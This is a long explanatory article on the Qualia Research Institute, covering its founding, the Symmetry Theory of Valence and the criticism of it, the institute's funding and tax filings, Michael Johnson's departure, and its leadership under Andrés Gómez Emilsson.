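# The Qualia Research Institute: its founding, its funding, Michael Johnson's departure and its leadership since

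## How did two bloggers come to found the Qualia Research Institute?

The Qualia Research Institute (QRI) is a small California nonprofit that studies consciousness, and above all what makes experiences feel good or bad. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the hurt of pain. *History & 2021 Strategy* (Zuckerman, 2021), an insider's account by Andrew Zuckerman, who was then executive director, lists the institute's goals as a precise mathematical language for consciousness, an understanding of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is), and technology that improves people's lives on a large scale. Zuckerman also describes a more concrete ambition, a "valence meter" that would measure how good or bad a state of mind feels.

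The institute grew out of two blogs. Andrés Gómez Emilsson wrote one of them, Qualia Computing, from 2015. He had earned a first degree in symbolic systems and a master's in computational psychology at Stanford University. According to his biography on Obsolete, he also co-founded the Stanford Transhumanist Association there. Transhumanists want to use technology to change the human condition. The blog's index lists its aims: to catalogue every possible state of consciousness, to identify what experience does computationally, and to find the function that takes a formal description of a conscious state and returns its place on the scale from pain to pleasure.

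Michael Edward Johnson wrote on a blog called Opentheory. Zuckerman's timeline lists him as writing independently from 2016, though a footnote in the same document cites his 2015 essay on improving the quality-adjusted life year, a standard measure of health and well-being. He also wrote the book that gave the later institute its theory.

### The argument of *Principia Qualia*

Johnson published *Principia Qualia* in November 2016. It opens by reviewing what neuroscientists know about pleasure and pain, and Johnson finds no definition of either there. The Qualia Research Institute's wiki article *PrincipiaQualia* explains that wanting and liking are separate processes in the brain. A drug addict may want intensely but enjoy little, and an advanced meditator may enjoy a great deal while wanting almost nothing. The article adds that some brain regions contribute more to pleasure than others,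 but nobody knows which property makes a region a "pleasure centre".

Johnson blamed philosophical confusion more than a lack of data. He wanted a theory that began with physics and ended in something like an equation. He took as his model integrated information theory (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's attempt to start with a physical system and derive a mathematical object that describes its experience. Johnson had doubts about IIT's mathematics but kept its goal.

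Gómez Emilsson posted an extract from the central part of the book on his own blog in May 2017. In it Johnson (2017), in *Principia Qualia*, starts from three principles:

- Qualia formalism is the hypothesis that for every conscious experience there is a mathematical object with the same structure. If orange looks closer to red than to blue, something in the object corresponds to that.
- Qualia structuralism adds that this object has a rich internal structure, so that one can speak of its shape and probably of distances within it.
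- Valence realism is the view that valence is a real, well-defined property of conscious states, one that science could in principle measure.

He defends each principle by asking what would follow if it were false. If consciousness had no mathematical description, there would be no formal knowledge of it to discover, and he takes the history of science to suggest that phenomena do not stay unquantifiable. If experience had no structure, people could not predict their own feelings as well as they do. If valence were not real, nobody could say much about ethics with confidence, yet people behave as if some experiences really are better than others. This last argument is the weakest, because people can act as though experiences had exact values even if no such values exist.

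The argument depends mainly on the next step, which is that if the object mirrors the experience, a clean distinction in one must also hold in the other. Pleasantness seems to belong to an experience as a whole, to be simple, to have no parts, and to matter. Johnson therefore looks for a mathematical property with the same features, and he collects hints about which one it might be. Music gives far more pleasure than its social uses seem to explain. Infants of two and four months already respond to consonance, the quality of notes that sound well together. Hearing two favourite songs at once feels much worse than hearing either alone. He concedes that this is not a deduction, but he thinks the hints point to symmetry. His Symmetry Theory of Valence (STV) is the hypothesis that the more symmetrical the object describing an experience is, the more pleasant the experience.

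A symmetry is a change that leaves a thing as it was. A square looks the same after a turn of 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or a flip across any of its four axes. Counting the option of leaving it alone, it has eight symmetries. An oblong has four, and a lopsided four-sided figure has only one, which is leaving it alone. The full set of an object's symmetries is called its symmetry group, and in a 2023 paper Johnson took the size of this group as the standard measure for STV. He added that nobody may be able to calculate it for a mind in the foreseeable future. One point out of place can break a symmetry, while each extra dimension makes more symmetries possible, and he could not tell which effect would be larger.

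In a second illustration, Johnson uses a major chord as his example of a pleasant sound, white noise as a neutral one and nails on a chalkboard as an unpleasant one. The frequencies in a major chord have a ratio of about 4:5:6, so the combined wave soon repeats, and shifting it by one repeat leaves it unchanged, whereas white noise has no such pattern.

These are only illustrations, because STV concerns the experience and not the sound or shape that prompts it. The Qualia Research Institute's *Symmetry Theory of Valence* notes that a catchy song can be enjoyable but still a poor fit for work on a hard problem, and that lying on a beach may not be pleasant for someone who feels restless.

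Nobody had the required mathematical object for a real brain, so Johnson proposed indirect tests. He assumed that symmetry in brain activity would roughly track symmetry in the object. More pleasant brain states should then be easier to compress, since a regular pattern takes less space to describe. He also predicted that rhythmic magnetic stimulation of the thalamus, deep in the brain, should feel much better at 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 hertz and further harmonics than at the slightly mistuned 1.01, 2.01, 3.98, 6.02 and 7.99. A cheaper version would stimulate the vagus nerve through the ear, in or out of time with music.

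These predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong, and many theories of consciousness make none that are. But confirming them would not show that consonance and pleasure are the same thing, as Johnson claims, because all three tests look for a correlation. A reader called Sam, commenting under the extract in March 2018, suggested that consonance might often trigger pleasure without being pleasure.

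### Objections, and a sceptical co-founder

Some critics found the framework reasonable but objected to its final step. They argued that STV goes straight from physics to feeling, skipping the chemistry, neuroscience and psychology in between. If physical symmetry were a proxy for felt symmetry, they said, a uniform rock would count as happy. They also thought it would be bad to maximise symmetry, because people value interest and variety, which resemble complexity more than simplicity. Johnson had noted a related problem in the book itself, which is that a system pushed towards maximum symmetry rapidly loses consciousness by IIT's measure.

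Johnson answered that symmetry often appears at several scales at once, and that this might let a theory built up from physics reach psychology. He denied that the book recommends filling the universe with pleasure, and said he had since moved away from hedonic utilitarianism, the ethics of maximising pleasure, towards virtue ethics. These replies don't address the rock, but a distinction he had drawn in an earlier exchange does. STV is about symmetry in the object that describes an experience, which is not the same as symmetry in a stimulus or even in a brain network, so a rock that has no experience has no valence however regular its crystals. But Johnson's own tests use brain activity, so they assume that the two kinds of symmetry go together.

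Another criticism was that one could program an agent to seek, avoid or ignore symmetrical states, so valence under STV might have nothing to do with what the agent wants. Johnson largely accepted this in principle. He said that behaviour and valence have no direct causal link in his theory, but that evolution usually ties them closely together, and that a creature that sought suffering would be extraordinarily hard to evolve.

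Gómez Emilsson also took time to accept the theory. During a public dispute over it in 2021, he said that he had started out very sceptical and needed about three years to become convinced. He considered whether good feeling might depend on the brain's computations, such as how well it predicts its surroundings, but came to think that the feeling depends on the underlying physical activity. Experiences in meditation and other unusual states did much to persuade him, though outsiders cannot easily check that kind of evidence. If the three years ran from the book's publication, he was still making up his mind when the institute became a charity.

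Despite his doubts, Gómez Emilsson worked on Johnson's theory, and in 2017 he proposed a way to apply it to brain scans. The two men later explained the method on a podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *On Consciousness, Qualia, and Meaning with Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2019). The neuroscientist Selen Atasoy had shown how to describe brain activity as a weighted sum of the brain's natural resonances, much as one can break a chord down into notes. Gómez Emilsson's method was to measure the dissonance between each pair of resonances present at a given moment and add up the results. A laboratory could calculate this total, and the lower it was, the more pleasant the state should be.

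### From a shared name to a registered charity

The name was in use well before the legal entity existed. By the end of 2016 Johnson was signing himself "Mike, Qualia Research Institute" in an appeal to effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. He told them that a handful of researchers were working on the problem, mostly Gómez Emilsson and himself. When Gómez Emilsson posted the extract from the book in May 2017, he introduced Johnson as a colleague from the institute. Qualia Computing's *Qualia Formalism in the Water Supply* (2018) describes a small group representing QRI at The Science of Consciousness, a large academic conference that Gómez Emilsson had attended two years earlier with the philosopher David Pearce.

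According to Zuckerman, Romeo Stevens joined the pair in 2017 to help advance their research. Sources differ on whether he was a founder. Zuckerman writes that Stevens, Johnson and Gómez Emilsson incorporated QRI together in December 2018. The topic page *Qualia Research Institute* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives the same month and the same three names. The institute's later wiki article about itself names only Gómez Emilsson and Johnson as founders and gives the year as 2018.

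The three-founder version has better support. Zuckerman wrote only two years after the founding, and he thanks Johnson and Gómez Emilsson for comments on his draft. Johnson has also called Stevens his co-founder. 501c3 Lookup's *Qualia Research Institute*, which copies records from the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), lists the organisation "in care of" Romeo Stevens. The shorter list fits the history of the ideas, since Johnson and Gómez Emilsson wrote the blogs and the book.

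According to Zuckerman's timeline, the founders incorporated QRI "as a 501c(3) non-profit" in December 2018. That date needs some care because the description combines two events. A corporation is formed when a state accepts its papers, and the IRS decides separately whether it qualifies for 501(c)(3) status, the charitable tax status that lets donors deduct their gifts.

December 2018 is the "ruling date" in the IRS data, meaning the date of the tax exemption. An organisation has to exist before it can apply, so the institute was incorporated earlier, perhaps only by weeks. Cause IQ, a directory of nonprofits, gives 2018 as the year of formation but no month. The same IRS data describe the charity's mission as "neuroanatomy research", with money for papers, conferences, postdoctoral stipends, laboratory time and equipment, which gives little hint of the theory of valence behind it.

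Zuckerman says the founders chose a charity over a company because they wanted to do basic research first, and a company would have had to hurry towards a product that customers wanted. QRI still expected that its technology might one day lead to commercial spin-offs. They also decided against a university because many of QRI's ideas came from outside established approaches, and Zuckerman thought academic pressures left little room to pursue them. He gives the example of trip reports, detailed first-person descriptions of psychedelic experiences, which QRI regards as important data but did not expect journals to print.

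He gave these reasons in 2021, in a document that also asked for donations, so they may be tidier than the thinking in 2018. In the same document he acknowledged a drawback of independence, since the institute's plans for that year included finding professional researchers who could review its methods.

### Why people in AI safety took notice

The last part of *Principia Qualia* discusses which values to give an artificial intelligence. A common proposal was to have the machine infer human values from people's behavior. Johnson objected that such a system, like any machine-learning system, can learn the wrong thing from its examples, and that human values are themselves vague and inconsistent. He thought good answers to AI safety would need a science of valence, though that science would not solve the problem on its own.

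In May 2019 Johnson and Gómez Emilsson made the case on the AI Alignment Podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Johnson told the host, Lucas Perry, that AI safety has a technical problem and a political one, and that QRI worked mainly on the philosophical problem of what people are trying to achieve with AI.

Many in the field accepted the complexity of value, a view that Johnson traced to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It holds that human values occupy a tiny region of a space with very many dimensions, and that a machine that misses this region even slightly loses nearly everything worth having. Johnson suggested an alternative, the "unity of value" thesis. Eating ice cream, living in a just society and spending time with a loved one might all be good because of the positive valence they share. If so, human values would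 be much easier for a machine to get right. His evidence was that a chocolate bar and a religious experience activate the same brain regions. That supports a common ingredient in pleasure, but it doesn't settle whether people value justice only for the pleasure it brings. The complexity view depends on people valuing things other than pleasure.

The founders also disagreed with many AI researchers about what could be conscious. They reject functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on what a system does and not on what it is physically made of. Johnson argued that if someone shakes a bag of popcorn, there is no objective way to say which algorithm the moving kernels have run, so a functionalist cannot say for certain whether the shaking simulated someone in agony. He argued that a theory that ties consciousness to physical states would give a definite answer. If he is right, the welfare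 of an AI system depends on its hardware as well as its software. Johnson imagined future programming tools that would take into account what a computation feels like.

Perry asked where valence realism leads, and whether everything would end up as "hedonium", matter that does nothing but feel pleasure. Johnson said he disliked big unilateral moves. Gómez Emilsson suggested keeping humanity's options open and learning more about consciousness before choosing.

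## Who worked at the institute, and who paid for it?

The institute had founders but no staff for its first few months as a charity. Three interns, Andrew Zuckerman, Quintin Frerichs and Kenneth Shinozuka, arrived in May 2019. Frerichs, a computer science graduate, joined full-time that July, and Zuckerman calls him the first employee. Cause IQ reproduces a line from a tax filing about the director of engineering, which was Frerichs's title. That line instead describes the institute as having "one full time contractor" in 2020, who worked mainly on analysing brain scans.

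In January 2020 QRI held a small fundraiser to keep Frerichs on salary. Sean McGowan volunteered to help set it up. Between April and July Zuckerman helped organise two "work-sprint" internships, in which 15 interns worked on technical, written and organisational projects. One of the interns, Mackenzie Dion, stayed on part-time through the autumn with Zuckerman and McGowan. Zuckerman became executive director in December.

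By January 2021, QRI described a core team of six. Johnson and Gómez Emilsson directed research together, Zuckerman ran the organisation and Frerichs led engineering. Dion, still an undergraduate, handled operations and fundraising, and McGowan coordinated research and development. Everyone except the two research directors had started as an intern or volunteer. Most of the six were unpaid. Zuckerman said the institute had spent its money on a full-time salary for Frerichs, a part-time salary for McGowan, intern stipends, prototyping equipment, software and travel.

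### The appeal for $1.5 million

Zuckerman put total spending since 2018 at about $125,000, or $62,500 a year. He then asked donors for $1.5 million to cover the next two years, which is 12 times the earlier annual rate.

QRI would first use the money to pay its core team. It also wanted to hire a signal-processing engineer, a computational neuroscientist and a software engineer, and Zuckerman said it had already identified candidates. Some of its brain-scan analyses had taken more than seven days each, so he wanted computers that could run them ten times faster. He also hoped for a shared workplace once the pandemic allowed.

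The Qualia Research Institute posted the same appeal on the EA Forum. The philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the project sounded exciting but that he saw no case for prioritising it. He expected AI to change the world within a few decades. If that went badly, he argued, research on valence would matter little, and if it went well, people could do the research later with better tools. Johnson answered that effective altruists were trying to maximise utility without a good understanding of what utility is. He also thought some decisions about AI might turn out better if people understood consciousness first.

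Kokotajlo had once had a similar worry, that an AI with a mistaken theory of consciousness might kill everyone by copying their minds into computers, believing it was doing them a favour. But he had come to think that making AI good at philosophy was more promising than solving the philosophy beforehand. They disagreed largely about whether the work could wait, and if it could, the charity had a weaker case for asking for money immediately.

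### What the tax filings show

US nonprofits report their income, spending, officers and pay each year on Form 990. Siviq, a website that republishes these returns, has the institute's 2024 return, which lists five years of gifts. QRI received $139,087 in 2020, $607,577 in 2021 and $106,345 in 2022. The two years after the appeal brought in $713,922, a little under half the $1.5 million target. Gifts from 2020 to 2024 totaled $1,180,392, still short of the target.

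Still, 2021 was a very good year by the institute's standards, and it received more than four times as much in gifts as in 2020. Its income then fell sharply. The figures below for 2022 come from Intellispect, another site that republishes returns, and those for 2023 and 2024 come from Siviq.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Shortfall | Assets at year end | Officers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
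| 2022 | $106,345 | $204,537 | $98,192 | $329,335 | $137,501 |
| 2023 | $285,312 | $354,144 | $68,832 | $260,503 | – |
| 2024 | $140,681 | $291,314 | $150,633 | $157,564 | $142,080 |

The institute spent more than it took in every year and covered the gap from savings. It seems to have started 2022 with roughly $430,000 (that year's closing assets plus its shortfall), so a good part of the money from 2021 probably paid for later work. At the end of 2024 it had enough assets to cover about six and a half months of spending at that year's rate, without new gifts. It held $27,012 of those assets at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The 2024 return also records a $47,694 rise in the value of its investments, without which its savings would have shrunk further.

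QRI's spending stayed far below the $750,000 a year it had hoped for, and most of the growth was outside the payroll. Pay, including payroll taxes, rose from about $151,600 in 2022 to $168,400 in 2024. Over the same period, spending on miscellaneous outside services rose from $1,534 to $82,359, and the institute reported $17,414 of travel expenses in 2024 after none in 2022. Legal fees fell from $18,220 to $750.

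An outside accountant prepared the 2024 return, but no independent accountant audited the accounts. The return's explanation of outside services still uses an old figure, $1,534, evidently copied from an earlier year. The return also lists zero voting board members but marks five people as directors or trustees. The written descriptions are therefore weak evidence of what anyone did in a particular year, though these problems don't make the totals wrong.

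In November 2025 the institute sought money again, asking in *QRI Research Revealed* (2025) for $1.5 million for its 2026 research programme alone. That is more than five times what it spent in 2024 and nearly 11 times what it received in gifts that year. At the fundraising event in San Francisco, Christine Peterson, a long-time supporter, said the institute deserved at least a million dollars a year. She said it worked with "a tiny team and an extraordinarily small budget", and the filings support her description of the budget.

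### A small payroll and many helpers

Intellispect, Cause IQ and Siviq list four employees for 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively, and 2024 is the latest year with a figure. Form 990 counts everyone on the payroll at any point in the year, so the four may not all have worked full-time. In 2022 Gómez Emilsson earned $70,000 as president and executive director, Hunter Meyer earned $67,501 as secretary and treasurer, and everyone else earned $8,104 in total. In 2024 Gómez Emilsson earned $64,164, Meyer earned $77,916, and the remaining staff earned $26,326 in total.

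The Qualia Research Institute's *A Review of 2024 and Plans for 2025* describes a team of two full-time employees. They were probably the two officers, Gómez Emilsson and Meyer, given how much of the payroll went to them. But the 2024 return lists Gómez Emilsson at 15 hours a week and Meyer at 10. Those hours may cover only their duties as officers, since Gómez Emilsson was also director of research and, according to the return, the board originally set his salary for that job.

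Few of the 2021 team remained. The Qualia Research Institute's *The Team* thanks 33 people who were "previously involved" or who help from time to time, including all six of the 2021 core members except Gómez Emilsson.

With so few staff, the institute has depended on people it did not employ. In 2021 the Qualia Research Institute reported partnerships with King's College London, Imperial College London and the Czech National Institute of Mental Health that let it analyse clinical data from their research on psychedelics. Researchers from Harvard Medical School and the Emergent Phenomenology Research Consortium worked with it on recordings of brain activity during jhana, a state of deep absorption in meditation. Such data would have been expensive for a small charity to collect on its own.

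Zuckerman wrote that QRI had received many requests from people who wanted to help, and that it would now build its staff through "top-down hiring". Once the money arrived, the institute would advertise specific posts and approach suitable candidates, including postdoctoral researchers. It would direct other enthusiasts to a new Reddit forum and an existing Facebook group. He also promised tighter feedback for team members, task-tracking software, quarterly goals and better records of spending, which suggests that the institute had been run informally.

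Most of the money the plan depended on did not come, but open volunteering continued. The Qualia Research Institute's *Volunteer Projects* still invites people to contribute, for example by sharing brain scans or descriptions of unusual states of consciousness. An undated form, the institute's *General Application*, covers employees, interns and volunteers. It says that there are no open positions and that the institute will contact applicants if it needs them. It also strongly encourages familiarity with "the QRI memeplex", meaning the institute's shared ideas.

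By 2024 the institute called itself a think tank and did much of its work through short gatherings. It held one retreat near Stockholm, mainly to discuss strategy. For another, in Tepoztlán, Mexico, it brought together eight specialists, mostly computer scientists and mathematicians, for two weeks to build software based on its theories. For its pilot studies of psychedelics the year before, it had assembled meditators, experienced drug users, physicists and mathematicians, who wrote reports on their own experiences. In *get involved*, the institute invites outsiders to apply for similar retreats.

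Collaborators including Chris Percy and Alfredo Parra also wrote academic papers, and supporters ran local groups. In 2024 the institute hosted four official meetups and its supporters organised another 12. This is a cheap way to get a wide range of skills, but the retreats suit people who already find the ideas interesting. It is less clear that they could replace the professional reviewers that QRI had said it wanted in 2021.

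### Where the gifts came from

The institute describes itself as relying entirely on donors, but it is hard to tell from public records who they are. Cause IQ names three organisations that passed money to it:

- Fidelity Investments Charitable Gift Fund gave $175,000.
- Endaoment, which handles gifts of cryptocurrency, gave $20,199. Cause IQ had also recorded a separate grant of $50,030 from it in December 2023.
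- The American Online Giving Foundation gave $11,555.

These are intermediaries. With a donor-advised fund such as Fidelity's, someone gives money to the fund, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends a charity to receive the money. The grant then appears under Fidelity's name. So the $175,000 might have come from one rich supporter or from several people, and it doesn't show what Fidelity thought of the research.

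The Qualia Research Institute has a web page honouring people who have given more than $20,000. In its newsletter *A Year in Review* (2022), the institute also singles out "Winslow" and "Olaf" among people who "really stepped up this year". They are almost certainly the directors Winslow Strong and Olaf Carlson-Wee, but it's unclear from the newsletter whether they gave money, time or both.

QRI also had some income besides donations. Meyer (2022), in *A Year in Review*, invited supporters to buy packs from "Magical Creatures", a line of scents that QRI had designed, and in 2024 the institute was offering a pack to donors who gave at least $100. The only large sum that was not a gift was $98,027 of "program service" revenue (payment for the charity's own activities) in 2023, about a third of that year's income. In 2024 this revenue, labelled "research", fell to $292.

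### Directors and advisers

QRI has had a board of directors and an advisory board, which includes several well-known people. A charity's directors are legally responsible for it, approve its policies and oversee its officers. Advisers lend their expertise, and often their reputation, but have no legal power to govern.

Intellispect lists Gómez Emilsson, Carlson-Wee and Strong as trustees for 2022. Carlson-Wee founded Polychain Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm. The Foresight Institute's *Winslow Strong* describes Strong as a former probability researcher who became interested in consciousness through meditation and co-founded Palo Alto Neuroscience, a company working on brain-wave feedback. The board adopted written policies on whistleblowers and on keeping documents in July 2022. The 2024 return also lists David Langer and the philosopher David Pearce as directors. Carlson-Wee,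 Strong, Langer and Pearce each worked about two hours a week without pay.

The advisers were part of the 2021 push for money and credibility. Two days after Zuckerman's appeal, *Welcoming QRI's Board of Advisors* (Dion, 2021) introduced five of them: Pearce; Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Robin Carhart-Harris, a leading psychedelics researcher; Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten; and Shamil Chandaria, then a strategic adviser at the AI company DeepMind. QRI also had three "strategic advisors": Romeo Stevens, who had moved into the role in December 2020; the writer and health entrepreneur Milan Griffes; and the venture investor Trey Jennings.

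The institute's 2024 review still listed Pearce, Carhart-Harris and Chandaria as advisers. It also included Luca Turin, a scientist known for his work on smell, and two meditation teachers who joined that year, Roger Thisdell and Wystan Bryant-Scott. It left out Alexander and Zaremba, and QRI's team page now lists Zaremba as a past or occasional contributor. Whatever his formal position, Alexander remained friendly to the institute. He spoke at its November 2025 fundraiser, where he called QRI "amazing" and said that understanding consciousness required people who were brilliant, focused and "extremely crazy".

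## When did Michael Johnson leave, and what is known about why?

Michael Johnson stepped down as executive director before he left the institute. He had held the post since at least May 2019, when the Future of Life Institute listed him under that title on its podcast page. Zuckerman took over in December 2020, and QRI announced the change on 25 January 2021.

According to Johnson's announcement, *Introducing Andrew Zuckerman, QRI’s New Executive Director* (2021), the institute had brought Zuckerman in to make a video explaining its mission. By the third week Johnson had privately picked him as a future executive director, and over about two years Zuckerman took on more of the work. Johnson thought the institute had outgrown its start as "a small informal research collective" and that Zuckerman could deal with the wider world. He also wanted his own time back, writing that the change would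 "once again free me up for the deep work" that he believed had been most valuable to QRI.

Nothing in the announcement suggests that he planned to leave. Zuckerman listed him that day as co-director of research alongside Gómez Emilsson.

### The forum dispute of 2021

Later in 2021, Johnson posted a short primer on STV to his blog and the EA Forum. He presented the theory as QRI's candidate for a universal account of pleasure and pain, and wrote that dissonance in the brain and suffering "always" occur together. The post drew 87 comments, and its score fell to minus 10.

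The sharpest questions came from a critic at Princeton University who knew the field and asked what evidence linked dissonance, as QRI measured it, to suffering. The critic thought this would be easy to test by scanning people's brains and questioning them, and that electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, would be even cheaper. Scanning at Princeton was free and QRI had people connected with the university, so the critic did not accept lack of money as an excuse. The critic also complained that nobody at QRI seemed to have a doctorate in neuroscience, and that QRI was making very confident claims while seeking hundreds of thousands of dollars.

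Johnson thought the criticism relied too much on credentials, but he acknowledged that QRI had no peer-reviewed results on the question. QRI was looking for signs of harmony in scans of people in jhana and of people who had taken MDMA. He said the first results seemed promising, and he hoped to have a paper under review within six months. He rejected EEG because he thought it could not locate signals in the brain precisely enough for QRI's analysis.

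The data he described could test only part of the claim. Jhana and MDMA can both produce intense pleasure, so harmony in those scans would support the part of the theory about pleasure, but it would not show that dissonance is present whenever someone suffers.

The critic also asked why it should hurt when brain regions fire out of step, since the brain seems to use such differences to keep similar memories apart. Johnson answered that firing out of step is not the same as dissonance. In his sense, two rhythms are dissonant only if their frequencies interact strongly but share no common pattern, like C and C sharp played together on a piano. That made the theory clearer, but the critic replied that nobody had shown that clashing brain rhythms feel bad the way clashing notes sound bad.

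Other readers objected that even if every experience has a mathematical description, it does not follow that symmetry in the description is pleasure. Johnson agreed, calling this step "a huge, huge, huge jump" and his best educated guess after about seven years of thought. One reader pointed out that very regular brain activity carries little information and, at the extreme, is a seizure. Another answered that some seizures are blissful. The first reader replied that some are also terrifying, and thought the difference depended on where in the brain they occur.

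Gómez Emilsson argued that STV was easy to caricature as a claim about symmetrical shapes or harmonious music. He said QRI's odd-sounding claims already took the obvious objections into account, and he cited his own slow conversion to the theory. One critic took this as a request to become more suggestible before judging the theory. Johnson replied that some of QRI's advisers had also started out sceptical, which he suggested was a reason to withhold judgement, though not proof.

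One forum member tried to turn the disagreement into forecasts. Johnson gave these answers:

- He thought it possible that a single neuroscience paper by him or Gómez Emilsson would pass 100 citations by the end of 2026.
- He thought it unlikely that QRI's articles on STV would collect 3,000 academic citations by the end of 2031.
- He expected QRI to exist in 2031 with a budget of more than $250,000 a year, a level its spending had already passed by 2023.

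He preferred other measures of success, such as support from distinguished scientists and devices built on the theory. He also suggested that STV might be useful even if false, because the brain might still work by seeking harmony.

Johnson later accepted part of the blame for the reception. He said he had written the primer for people who already followed QRI, and that its confidence and dense terminology put off a wider audience. A reader who admired the institute's work agreed about the tone and worried that QRI saw STV as something to prove rather than to test. Another reader passed on a message from an acquaintance who had found some of Johnson's earlier work sensible but lost confidence because the replies did not seem to spell out the core of the theory.

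### Dating the departure

Johnson was still speaking for QRI during that dispute. He mentioned talking to the team about new data, and said he had paid himself that month for the first time "after nearly five years". If he was counting from *Principia Qualia*, published in November 2016, he wrote this around autumn 2021.

Johnson had left by June 2023. According to the Qualia Research Institute's wiki article on the book, he published his follow-up paper that month "after his departure from QRI". His departure therefore falls within a period of less than two years, which the tax returns help to narrow.

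The 2022 return, which Intellispect reproduces, does not list Johnson or Zuckerman as an officer or director. Form 990 requires filers to list everyone who held such a post at any time in the year. A co-director of research might not count as an officer or sit on the board, so Johnson could have stayed on for some of 2022 without being listed. If he did, he earned little, because almost all of that year's pay went to the two officers.

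In its 2022 newsletter, the Qualia Research Institute called Gómez Emilsson "our Director of Research" and did not mention a co-director. It also did not name Johnson, even in its list of people who had given special help that year. There could be other reasons for leaving him out, but the omission is consistent with the tax return. Johnson most likely left between the autumn of 2021 and the end of 2022, probably early in that period.

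Zuckerman's exit is equally hard to date. An executive director is clearly an officer, so his absence from the 2022 return suggests that he had given up the job before that year began. The return lists Gómez Emilsson as executive director. But it also says the executive director redesigned the website and saw projects from the 2020 internships through to publication. That sounds like Zuckerman, who had helped organise those internships and had promised a new publishing site in his plan for 2021. QRI has left old wording in its returns before, so the passage may describe his work in 2021. If so, he ran the institute for roughly a year.

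According to the 2024 return on Siviq, Gómez Emilsson also stayed on as director of research, so he ended up with all the work that Johnson had tried to divide in January 2021.

The wiki, the newsletter and the tax returns do not explain why Johnson left, and the wiki mentions his departure only in passing. None of them connects it with the forum dispute, money or a disagreement between the founders. The dispute probably came within a year or so of his departure, but the timing alone is not evidence that it caused him to leave. During the dispute he was still talking about papers he hoped to finish and ideas he was excited to test.

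### What Johnson has worked on since

Johnson continued to write about consciousness under his own name. His biography page describes him as a philosopher and neuroscientist and lists *It From Bit, Revisited* (2022) among his selected publications.

Johnson still held STV after the criticism of 2021. In June 2023 he restated it in *Qualia Formalism and a Symmetry Theory of Valence*, which the Qualia Research Institute's wiki describes as mainly a shorter version of *Principia Qualia*.

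Johnson's newer idea is vasocomputation, the proposal that tension in blood vessels helps hold the brain's expectations in place. *Sources & further reading*, a website that explains the theory, dates his main essay on it to July 2023. Johnson explained the mechanism to the biologist Michael Levin in *Discussion with Michael Johnson 1*, on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast. Vessel walls contain smooth muscle, which can lock while contracted. A locked vessel limits the blood that reaches nearby neurons, so they lack the resources to rewire and their pattern of activity stays fixed. Johnson treats that fixed pattern as a prediction about the world. Someone bitten by a dog, for example, might keep expecting dogs to bite. He thinks such a "latch" could last for minutes, hours or perhaps decades. Trauma would then be a set of latches that never released, and meditation might work partly by loosening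 them. He added that some of the tension is probably necessary, so releasing all of it might not be good for anyone.

In support, he cited research suggesting that blood flow in healthy tissue can vary more than twentyfold, and that changes in blood flow come before changes in neural activity. Those findings make it plausible that blood vessels influence what neurons do, but they do not show that vessels store expectations, let alone for decades. Johnson suggested looking for this by tracking fine changes in vascular tension as meditators progress. He expects that networks that closed in early childhood might reopen. When Levin asked whether anyone had measured how far the vascular system acts as an integrated whole, Johnson said he had not seen such work.

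Levin raised another version of the rock objection, using a magnet whose parts are all aligned. Johnson replied that a magnet may not be conscious, and that he expected a trade-off between the complexity that consciousness needs and the simplicity that makes a mind harmonious. In a second conversation, the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion with Michael Johnson 2*, they talked about whether single cells are conscious and might act as "pixels" of experience.

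Johnson also returned to machine consciousness in *A Paradigm for AI Consciousness* (Johnson, 2024), which argues that atoms are a firmer basis for a theory of consciousness than bits of information. He borrows the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of "branchial space", which maps how the possible states of a physical system branch and relate to one another. Johnson thinks that an object's true shape lies in that space, that electromagnetism is a good guide to that shape, and that brains and computers have very different shapes there. If so, a computer could imitate a person's behaviour without having anything like that person's experience. He also suggests that the demands of efficient computing may give some protection against "s-risk", the danger of suffering on an enormous scale.

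His latest dated work is an April 2025 revision of the vasocomputation essay. His biography lists no employer and directs readers to his own site, Opentheory.

### How the institute describes him now

In its wiki article about itself, the Qualia Research Institute still calls Johnson a co-founder and recommends his blog, noting that he "no longer works at QRI". It also credits him with a crucial part in shaping many of its basic ideas and describes most of his work since as compatible with its research and worldview.

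His ideas remain prominent at QRI. The wiki lists STV and neural annealing among the institute's original concepts. Neural annealing, a model Johnson set out in 2019, compares the brain to metal that becomes less brittle when heated and cooled slowly. QRI has since developed a newer version, Neural Field Annealing. In the 2022 newsletter that left Johnson out, the institute promised a paper on STV and how to test it.

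Johnson has kept up with QRI's research. His 2024 paper cites work by Gómez Emilsson and Chris Percy on how electromagnetic fields might set the boundaries of a conscious experience. His short biography does not mention the institute, but The Metagame, a podcast that interviewed him after his 2023 papers, introduced him as QRI's co-founder.

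## What has the institute done under Andrés Gómez Emilsson?

Andrés Gómez Emilsson directed QRI's research with Johnson in early 2021. By the end of 2022 he was running the institute as president, executive director and director of research. In public he mostly goes by president. *QRI Meetup in Mexico City*, Qualia Computing's undated invitation to the institute's first event in Mexico, calls him president and co-founder. Joy's interview about his approach, *Andrés Gómez Emilsson*, also calls him president.

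Hunter Meyer, the secretary and treasurer, has worked with Gómez Emilsson on operations. Zuckerman thanked Meyer as one of QRI's helpers in January 2021. In Qualia Computing's *QRI Copenhagen Meetup on October 23rd; and Reflections on Models of Consciousness^7* (2026), Gómez Emilsson thanked "Hunter and Marcin" for operational support at that summer's retreat. Marcin is probably Marcin Kowrygo, whom Zuckerman also listed as a helper in 2021.

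### A group that compares notes

QRI hopes to learn from unusual states of consciousness as physicists learn from particle accelerators, where extreme conditions reveal what ordinary ones hide. The community members who wrote the institute's wiki see faults in both usual ways of studying these states. They say academic researchers tend to give volunteers a simple questionnaire and follow up little. People who experiment alone can go much deeper, but nobody checks their thinking, and many come to believe that an outside intelligence caused what they saw. In QRI's "think tank" model, a group explores one substance in depth and its members talk regularly, partly to keep one another grounded.

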